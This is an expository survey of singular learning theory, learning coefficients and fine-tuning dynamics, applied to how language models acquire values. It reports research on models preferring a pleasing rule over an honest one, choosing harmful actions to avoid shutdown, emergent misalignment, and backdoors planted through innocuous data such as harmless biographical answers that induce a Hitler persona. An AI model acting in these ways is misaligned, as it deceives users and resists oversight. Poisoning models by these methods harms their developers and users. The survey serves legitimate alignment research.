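Bayesian learning is less strict than random drawing, because it does not discard every network that makes a mistake. It begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over weight settings, and after $n$ examples it gives each setting a posterior probability

$$p(w\mid D_n)\propto e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

where $D_n$ is the dataset and $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on it. If two settings start out equally probable and their losses differ by 0.01, the better one is 2.7 times as probable after 100 examples and about 22,000 times as probable after 1,000.

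The posterior probability of a solution is the total probability of all nearby parameter settings that behave almost the same way. A broad region of slightly worse settings can therefore be more probable than a narrow region of better ones.

Classical statistics deals with regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights has a measurable effect. Neural networks meet neither condition, which makes them singular. For example, if all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any values without affecting the output. The best weight settings of a network therefore tend to form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points.

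### The learning coefficient

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The constant $c$ and the multiplicity $m$, a whole number, matter less. If $\lambda$ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings fit almost perfectly. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe $\lambda$ as the number of bits it takes to specify a setting with half the remaining error.

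Suppose two weights, $a$ and $b$, are each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With the loss $a^2+b^2$, the settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. In any regular model, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives $a^2b^2$ as an example of a singular loss. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross, the near-optimal ones fill a band around it, and $\lambda$ is only 1/2.

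| Allowed loss $\varepsilon$ | Share of settings that qualify, loss $a^2+b^2$ | Share of settings that qualify, loss $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

From one row to the next, the share for the regular loss falls by a factor of 100, while the share for the singular loss falls by a factor of six or seven. The exponent 1/2 alone would give a factor of ten, but the logarithm in the formula makes the drop smaller.

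A large network has many separate solutions. The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution, so each solution has its own $\lambda$. A solution is "simple" in this sense if many nearby parameter settings fit almost as well, even if it has no short description or uses many features.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its unnormalized posterior probability, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. A rough calculation shows what it depends on. Settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, because the exponential makes them negligible. This leaves a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, in which each setting contributes about $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$, where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region. Multiplying the two and taking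 the negative logarithm gives

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

with natural logarithms. Watanabe's theorem makes this precise and adds terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$. It requires independent examples and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with lower $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is lower by 2 for the arithmetic assistant's pleasing rule than for its honest one. The odds in favour of the pleasing rule then grow roughly as $n^2$ and reach about a million to one after 1,000 examples. So further examples that fit both rules strengthen the preference, whereas under random drawing they would leave the odds between the two functions unchanged. They differ because the posterior penalizes weights with slightly higher loss more heavily as $n$ grows,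 which keeps narrowing the range of weights that have non-negligible probability.

If the losses differ, the preference can reverse. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a $\lambda$ that is lower by 10. The simpler solution has the lower free energy as long as

$$0.001\,n<10\log n$$

| Examples $n$ | Cost of the higher loss, $0.001n$ | Saving from the lower $\lambda$, $10\log n$ | Preferred solution |
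|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | Simpler |
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | Simpler |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | Neither |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | More accurate |

The change is abrupt. The odds are about 100 to 1 only 5,000 examples before or after the crossover. This calculation omits smaller terms that would move the crossover. If those terms favoured the simpler solution by 10, for example, the crossover would come at about 128,000 examples.

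### Where architecture, data and optimizer enter

The architecture and the data together determine the loss at every weight setting, so they determine $\lambda$ for every solution. The data also determine $n$ and the difference in loss between solutions. Pretrained starting weights could have an effect through the prior, if it favours settings near them. If the prior is fixed and rules out no settings, this effect is limited to the smaller terms, though these can matter when $n$ is small.

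The formula doesn't include the optimizer. If it described training exactly, training with SGD, Adam or Muon would favor the same solutions. The differences researchers find when they swap optimizers must therefore come from something the formula omits.

An architecture can change $\lambda$ by squaring its weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Squaring has no such inverse at zero. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2$, so the best value of $\theta$ is zero and $\lambda=1/2$. If we write $\theta$ as $\phi^2$, the loss becomes $\phi^4$, which is below $\varepsilon$ whenever $\phi$ is smaller in size than $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ falls to 1/4. If the best value of $\theta$ were 1, $\lambda$ would be 1/2 either way. The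 squared architecture therefore makes solutions with many zero weights simpler, and at equal loss the posterior favours them. Gradient descent from small starting weights similarly favours such solutions, but because of the path that training takes.

### An argument about human values

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) uses this trade-off to argue that even very good data might not give a model the intended values. It considers a better dataset than the arithmetic assistant's, where the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. Suppose a shortcut complies on most inputs but gets rare cases wrong. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so the intended behaviour could have a much higher $\lambda$ than the shortcut. A Bayesian learner would then prefer the shortcut until $n$ passed the crossover. If SGD behaves similarly, with training steps in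 place of $n$, training could find the shortcut and perhaps keep it.

The argument holds only if the difference in loss is small, which depends on how often the two behaviours diverge in the training data. If they diverge on one example in 10,000, and the shortcut's loss is higher by 10 on each of those, the average difference is 0.001, as in the table. The 117,000 examples at the crossover would then include only about a dozen where they diverge. A developer who knew which cases mattered could easily add more, and Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting examples can change much of a model's behaviour. The danger is therefore greatest for distinctions that no one thought to include in the data.

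Whether the shortcut is preferred also depends on dataset size. If its loss is higher by 0.001, its $\lambda$ must be lower by more than $0.001\,n/\log n$. This threshold is about 1.1 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples and more than 300 million with ten trillion pretraining tokens, although the second figure is only a rough guide because tokens are not independent examples. The argument therefore applies more readily to fine-tuning, but the formula is less reliable there because, with so few examples, the influence of the pretrained weights could outweigh $\lambda\log n$.

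The premise that the intended values have the higher $\lambda$ is plausible, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not measure this. Values that take many words to describe need not have a high $\lambda$, and in a pretrained model the honest rule could even be the simpler one. The theory does not guarantee that the preferred solution is the intended one, as Levine notes, or that it is a shortcut.

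Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) as evidence that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. The transformers in this study learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. SGD first approached a solution that generalized, then converged to one that relied on memorization and had a higher estimated $\lambda$, which is the order the formula predicts. In this case, the simpler solution was the one that generalized, so favouring simplicity did not cause the problem.

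### Whether SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling

The evidence on this premise is mixed. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and Bayesian sampling favour many of the same functions, but Peleg and Hein found that SGD can do much better than random sampling. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a partial reconciliation by modelling the late stage of SGD as a particle diffusing slowly through a porous material, in which the pores are regions of low loss.

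Their theory uses two measures of a region. One is $\lambda$, which describes how much low-loss volume there is. The other is the spectral dimension $d_s$, which describes how fast SGD spreads into that volume. Once the spreading has settled down, the probability of finding SGD at weights $w$ is proportional to

$$e^{-L(w)/D},\qquad D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$$

where $\xi$ is the distance scale on which the theory describes SGD's movement, and the units make the friction constant equal to 1. Apart from the prior, the Bayesian posterior has the same form with $n$ in place of $1/D$. SGD's distribution is therefore a tempered posterior, meaning one with a stronger or weaker preference for low loss. The strength depends on how freely SGD can move, so SGD concentrates in places it can reach.

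Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion model on several kinds of network. In three language models with 1 to 33 million weights, the distance the weights travelled grew as a power of training time ($r^2=0.98$). They also confirmed a prediction that $d_s$ is never greater than $\lambda$, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They calculated $d_s$ by multiplying the measured exponent by $2\lambda$, so the prediction holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

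To test the link with the posterior, they trained many copies of a small network on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and an approximate Bayesian sampler ended in each. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the sampler did, but after tempering the two distributions were nearly identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose $\xi$ to make the theory match SGD's results, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. The sampler was also a form of noisy gradient descent, so it may have had some of the same difficulty reaching parts of weight space.

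The theory also leaves out much of what matters for values. Its formula holds within a region where $\lambda$ is roughly constant, whereas the crossover is between regions with different $\lambda$. It assumes large batches and a process that has settled down, which may never happen in a short fine-tuning run. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that it does not explicitly cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Levine cites Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian rule, but still considers it an open question whether gradient descent selects solutions as the posterior does.

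### Estimating the local learning coefficient

For large networks, nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) instead estimates it by disturbing the trained weights $w^*$ and recording how much the loss rises. A sampler draws nearby weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is usually $1/\log n$ and the second term keeps the samples close to $w^*$. The estimate is

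$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\big)$$

For a single weight with loss $w^2$, ignoring the second term, the average loss of the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the estimate. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches with random noise added at every step.

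The estimate depends on the step size, the value of $\gamma$ and how many early samples the researchers discard. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, the team tried a range of settings and judged partly by eye when the sampler had stabilized. Small batches also remove the theoretical guarantee that the estimate is unbiased, although *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports good agreement with a slower standard sampler on a small ReLU network. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the usual sampler can give plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that rescales its steps was more stable, and when its step size was too large, it failed in an obvious way.

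There are few exact theoretical values to check the estimates against. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds at the singular points where an earlier formula does not apply. The definition also assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but a partly trained network may be near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions.

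### Changing the preferred rule through the data

Because $\lambda$ depends partly on the data, a developer might be able to change which rule a network learns without adding any examples on which the rules disagree. Wang and Murfet tested this with transformers that classify strings of up to 40 brackets. The string "(())" is properly nested, while "())(" is not, although it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out all strings of the second kind, so a network could classify every training string correctly by either checking the nesting or comparing the counts. Testing on the omitted strings showed which rule a network had learned, because a network that checks nesting correctly rejects them and one that compares counts accepts them.

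For each of 1,024 training strings, Wang and Murfet estimated how $\lambda$ would change if that string counted slightly more in the loss. They did this for 30 trained networks, some of which checked nesting while others compared counts. Two kinds of near miss stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and giving them more weight should make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one type, and giving them more weight should make the counting rule more complex. Wang and Murfet then built one dataset rich in each kind and trained 100 new networks on each of these datasets and 100 on the original.

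| Training data | Measured change in $\lambda$ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | Rises for the nesting rule, barely changes for the counting rule | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | Falls for both rules, most for the nesting rule | 49.7% |

With the almost-nested strings, $\lambda$ changed as predicted, and all 100 networks learned to compare counts. The almost-equal strings also moved the networks in the intended direction, but for an unintended reason. They were supposed to raise $\lambda$ for the counting rule but lowered it for both rules. Wang and Murfet suspect that the changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes tiny ones. They did not compare their datasets with near misses chosen by common sense, so it is unclear how much the calculation helped.

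The added strings changed which rule the networks learned, even though both rules give each of those strings the same label and the strings were therefore no evidence for one rule over the other. If dispositions behave the same way, examples that seem unrelated to honesty could still affect whether an assistant is honest.

In a second experiment, the same researchers targeted the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million weights. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. When the tokens most closely tied to the circuit didn't count in training, it almost entirely failed to form. When those tokens counted two or four times as much as usual, it formed sooner. Some unrelated patterns also changed, and the calculations took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

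### Simple policies before accurate ones

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding its results. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free energy formula for this setting, replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The proof assumes that no run of events can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This is true, for example, if chance plays no part in the environment and the network can represent an optimal policy. For policies that are only locally the best, the theorem needs a further condition that researchers would have to check case by case.

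The formula suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. To test this, the team trained networks to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was on a random square in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Training typically went through three stages. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the $\lambda$ estimates over 25 networks.

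| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 ± 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of $\lambda$ rose, as predicted. Stopping training in the second stage would leave a mouse that mostly seeks the corner, though the optimal policy in that environment is to seek the cheese. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the argument in *You Are What You Eat*, because the data favoured the intended goal but the mouse still pursued a simpler one for a long time during training. Longer training then corrected this, which also fits the crossover.

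When a longer route to the cheese reduced the reward less, some networks skipped the second stage and went directly from the first to the third. Elliott and colleagues chose the main setting because it produced both transitions most often. They leave open how closely gradient descent follows the posterior, so the experiment supports the predicted order of the stages but not the predicted timing. Late in the third stage, the estimate of $\lambda$ gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Two models with the same dispositions can therefore differ in complexity, as measured by $\lambda$.

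### Values in large models

None of these studies shows that $\lambda$ determines or predicts the values of a large language model. Wang and Murfet cite earlier work that estimated local learning coefficients in models with billions of weights, so size alone is not the obstacle. They describe their own method's uses for alignment as prospective and say that the link between what it controls and safety-relevant behaviour needs more study.

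*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that a change in $\lambda$ does not show which computation changed, and that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to check the estimate against. The estimates can also be imprecise. At equal loss, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ multiplies the odds by $n$, but in the mouse experiment, estimates for networks with nearly the same behaviour had a standard deviation of 85. Estimates that vary this much could not predict whether an honest rule or a pleasing one would be preferred when the two are closely matched.

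A direct test would resemble the bracket experiment. Researchers would fine-tune some copies of a language model to be honest and others to please, estimate $\lambda$ for both on examples that fit either disposition, and check whether new copies trained only on those examples learn the disposition with the lower $\lambda$. Repeating the test with another optimizer would show how much accuracy the formula loses by omitting the optimizer.

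## How pretraining and fine-tuning data shape the spread of values

Singular learning theory describes where training tends to end, using a formula that leaves out the optimizer. A calculation that includes the optimizer predicts how a single fine-tuning step on one input changes the model's answers to other inputs, and therefore how a trained disposition begins to spread.

### How one step changes other answers

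Let $f(x)$ be a network's output on the input $x$. In a language model, this is a list of scores, one for each possible next token. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, with one row per score and one column per weight. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes $f(x)$ by about $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$.

Now fine-tune on $x$ for one step. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the chain rule gives $J(x)^\top g$ as the gradient with respect to the weights. The optimizer multiplies this by its preconditioner $P$ and the learning rate $\eta$:

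$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,P\,J(x)^\top g$$

The same change in the weights affects the output on any other input $x'$:

$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,J(x')\,P\,J(x)^\top g$$

The architecture and the pretraining data affect the formula through $J$, which depends on the network's layout and current weights. The optimizer affects it through $P$. The fine-tuning data determine $x$, and together with the loss they determine $g$. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues derived the formula for SGD, where $P$ changes nothing, and for sign descent, which resembles Adam early in training.

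In the linear model with two weights, $J(x)$ is the input, so its entries are the features of $x$. Suppose $x$ has the features (2,1) and $x'$ has the features (0,1). Gradient descent on $x$ moves the weights along (2,1). The output on $x$ then changes by $2\cdot2+1\cdot1=5$ units and the output on $x'$ by 1 unit, so a fifth of the change carries over to $x'$. The table shows how this fraction depends on the features of $x$ and on the optimizer.

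| Optimizer | $x$ has features (2,1) | $x$ has features (2,0) | $x$ has features (2,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1/5 | 0 | −1/5 |
| Sign descent | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Gradient descent with the second entry multiplied by 4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

In a real network, pretraining shapes the features. If it had given $x$ the features (2,0), nothing would carry over to $x'$ under any of these optimizers. Features of (2,−1) would push the answer on $x'$ the opposite way. The optimizer changes only the size of the effect here, but it can reverse the direction for other inputs, such as (−1, 1.5).

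Suppose the arithmetic assistant's features measure the evidence that an answer is correct and whether the user proposed it. Training the assistant to confirm correct answers then also makes it somewhat more likely to confirm wrong ones. This would not happen if pretraining had produced a network whose confirmations depended only on correctness.

An example's effect also depends on the size of $g$. With the usual loss for language models, $g$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. If the model already gives that token a probability of 0.99, its entry is only −0.01, and the example has almost no effect on anything else. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the formula for log-probabilities, which requires one more matrix because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the probability of all the others.

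### When the formula fails

The error of a single step grows with the square of the learning rate. Over many steps, the larger problem is that $J$ can change. For example, at the starting point of the model with squared weights, the formula predicts that a fifth of the change on (2,1) will carry over to (0,1), whatever the starting size $\alpha$ of the weights. This is nearly right for $\alpha=1$, but when the weights start very small, the features change so much during training that the prediction fails, and the trained model's output on (0,1) barely changes.

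Malladi and colleagues tested how far fine-tuning departs from the formula by training RoBERTa, an older language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On eight of the tasks, fine-tuning consistently showed what they call kernel behaviour, meaning that the features stayed about the same and a linear approximation around the pretrained weights achieved at least half of the improvement from real fine-tuning. The team chose the threshold of half by hand, and it is lenient.

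The approximation often failed when the prompt did not make the task resemble filling a gap in ordinary text. One such task was classifying questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. Malladi and colleagues also proved that very wide networks show kernel behaviour if pretraining has already brought them close to solving the task. The approximation should therefore work best when fine-tuning has little to change.

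Keeping the weights near their starting point also helps. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the pretrained weights. With squared loss, after training for a time $t$, that distance is at most

$$C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

where $C$ depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. The bound levels off at $C/\lambda$, whereas without the penalty it grows in proportion to $t$. A very strong penalty keeps the approximation accurate but can prevent the model from learning the task.

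Some evidence indicates that the pattern of influence between inputs lasts longer than these bounds suggest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the similarity between examples, measured by $J(x')J(x)^\top$, stays relatively stable during training while $g$ changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites similar evidence from Ren and Sutherland for language model fine-tuning. A change large enough to make a harmless assistant broadly harmful may still alter the features considerably, so the formula is a better guide to the early steps than to the final values.

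### Learned starting weights against architecture

Both the architecture and the starting weights affect $J$, so well-chosen weights might cancel a difference in architecture. In a study of 430 models, Bencomo and colleagues found that meta-learned starting weights removed most of the differences between four architectures in the concept-learning task. This worked less well in two harder tasks.

One task was to recognize handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, choosing among 20 after seeing five examples of each. The table gives the accuracy of networks with random starting weights after 200 training steps and of networks with meta-learned weights after one step. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence piece by piece.

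| Architecture | Random start | Learned start, 30 alphabets | Learned start, 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-layer network | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Learned starting weights reduced the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 61.7 points to 5.3. Meta-learning on only ancient alphabets increased the lead again, to 34.4 points. The architecture mattered more when the new task was less like the meta-learning tasks. The LSTM did badly even under the best conditions.

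The other task was to learn a remainder function, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, from noisy examples. The networks were meta-trained on divisors from 1 to 20 and then had to learn divisors from 21 to 40. All architectures failed. Even with an example for every number from 0 to 99, their mean squared errors were between 52 and 113, while networks with random starting weights had errors between 38 and 51 after one step. One LSTM kept producing curves like those for the old divisors, although the examples clearly fit a new one.

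So starting weights can both speed up learning and keep a network following old patterns when new data contradicts them. However, meta-learning tunes both the starting weights and the update step for a family of tasks. Ordinary pretraining does neither, so these results show how strong the effects of starting weights can be, but not their usual strength.

### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, including fiction about machines that turn on people. To measure the effect of such text, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents described AI systems behaving badly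 for one version and well for the other.

The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two actions to choose from. The harmful action was always tempting in some way, for example because it would help the AI avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the questions based on articles, but not the ones based on textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
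|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement extended to questions the documents did not cover. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not extend to those questions.

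All four models then went through the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. But the ranking of the models changed after this training, and the one that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI was now less misaligned than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

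Developers may get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Models trained on the good documents throughout pretraining made harmful choices 13.2% of the time after all further training. When about a tenth as many such documents were added in the last 1% of pretraining, the rate was 15.2%.

The study used one training run per condition and tested models only on choices between two described actions. A model could learn from the documents which option an AI usually picks in such stories without behaving that way in a long, realistic task. Tice and colleagues also found that the good documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, so a better disposition before fine-tuning does not necessarily limit how far a harmful one spreads afterwards.

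### Narrow data with a broader meaning

Fine-tuning data can evoke associations that a model learned in pretraining. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. None of the fine-tuning examples concerned inventions, but old bird names and telegraphs belong to the same period, and the model could have learned to connect them in pretraining.

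The same researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each was harmless, and none was enough to identify him. One gave Wagner as a favourite composer. After fine-tuning on these answers, the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A developer who checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove, because they were harmful only in combination.

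### Task matters more than topic

Earlier work by Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a model misaligned in conversations unrelated to programming. Those conversations differ from the training data in both topic and kind of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossing three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one). Each of the 12 combinations had its own dataset of 4,100 harmful answers. In one medical example, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether it is fine to stop, and the answer encourages them to simply stop taking the pills.

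Askin and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on one dataset at a time, then tested each model on all 12 combinations of domain and task. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. Misalignment spread widely in every case. Changing the domain usually made little difference, while changing the task often reduced misalignment sharply. But misalignment from training on either advice or tutoring spread strongly to the other. The team suggests this is because both tasks let the model tell the user directly what to do.

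Medicine, finance and sport may resemble one another more than summarizing resembles giving advice. To control how similar domains and tasks are, the researchers built an artificial language. Each input is a sequence of items, and each item can appear as several different strings of tokens, much as one idea can have several wordings. The domain determines which items occur and in what order. The task determines which items make up the answer, and each task has two acceptable versions. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 from random weights on both versions, fine-tuned it to give only version 1, and then trained it for ten steps towards version 2 on one task in one domain.

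In the case shown here, version 1 of the trained task was to find the first item that appears only once, and version 2 was to find the first item that repeats. The table shows how much version 2 answers increased, as a range across five domains.

| Task tested | Version 1 | Version 2 | Increase in version 2, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task | First unrepeated item | First repeated item | 84–93 |
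| Frequency | Most frequent item | Least frequent item | 59–78 |
| Position | Last item | First item | 28–39 |
| Ends or middle | First and last items | Middle item | 11–21 |
| Majority | Item that fills more than half the sequence | First other item | About 0 |

The increase on the trained task was nearly as large in a domain that shared almost nothing with the training domain. In a second artificial language, the researchers could vary domain similarity and task similarity separately. Both mattered, but task similarity had the stronger effect. The version 2 answers are not harmful, so the experiment is about how a preference between answers spreads, not what makes a preference bad.

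The one-step formula may explain this. If the network uses the same computation for a task in every domain, then $J(x)$ and $J(x')$ overlap strongly whenever $x$ and $x'$ involve the same task. Consistent with this explanation, across six tasks, version 2 spread more widely to other domains when the network had been more accurate on the task before the last round of training. A network that has not learned a task well may handle each domain separately, which would leave less shared computation for fine-tuning to change.

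The prompt also limits how much misalignment an answer can show. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room for coherent bad advice than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. Another language model rated 240 prompts on how much room they left for such advice, without seeing any answers, and the prompts it rated higher tended to receive more misaligned answers. Some differences between tasks may therefore reflect how easily a disposition can show in the answers rather than how far it has spread.

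Reversing the misalignment depended much less on the task. Further fine-tuning on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. This may be partly because the models had extensive safety training before the harmful fine-tuning.

### Changing the mix in pretraining

The artificial language also let Askin and colleagues change the pretraining data, which would be very expensive with a large model. They pretrained four copies of the network, with version 2 in 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% and 100% of the examples, and then fine-tuned all four to give version 1. Finally, they trained each copy towards version 2 on one task in one domain, once with an easy task and once with a hard one.

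With the easy task, the pretraining mix made little difference. In every copy, between 15% and 18% of the answers outside the trained combination were version 2. With the hard task, that share rose from about 7% to 15% as version 2 became more common in pretraining. Part of this increase might come from the network learning version 2 more thoroughly in the trained combination. But the rate outside the trained combination also rose as a share of the rate inside it, from 20% to 37%.

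Pretraining can thus affect how far later fine-tuning spreads, even when an intermediate round of training has taught every copy the same behaviour. The evidence is limited to one small network per mix and two tasks, and Askin and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for natural language.

### A trait carried by unrelated data

A disposition can spread through training examples that have no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on them. The student acquired the preference for owls. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned after training on its numbers, code or mathematical reasoning.

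Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about teachers and students that share starting weights. The one-step formula leads to a simple version of it. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

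$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J(x)^\top J(x)\,\delta$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's training left its output on $x$ unchanged. If the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step on some loss, training the student to imitate the teacher also lowers that loss for the student, to first order, even though the student is not trained on the examples that gave the teacher the trait.

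For instance, suppose the teacher is a copy of the two-weight model whose second weight has grown by 1. A student that imitates it on the input (2,1) increases its own second weight. The student also increases that weight on (2,−1), where the teacher's output is lower than the student's, because lowering the output there requires a larger second weight.

The theorem assumes small steps and access to the teacher's outputs, but a student trained on numbers takes many steps and sees only samples of those outputs. The theorem also offers no guarantee if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because $\delta$ is then a change from weights the student never had. When Cloud and colleagues trained students that did not share the teacher's starting weights, the trait did not transfer.

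### Whether the two models must match

More recent experiments show that the teacher and student models do not strictly need to match. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used families of small models that differ in only one or two aspects of their pretraining. Teachers were given a preference for an animal, and students trained on numbers the teachers generated were compared with control students whose teacher had no such preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain among only those students. "Initial weights" are the random weights from which pretraining began.

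| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of the data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not the pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
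| OLMo: pretraining text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

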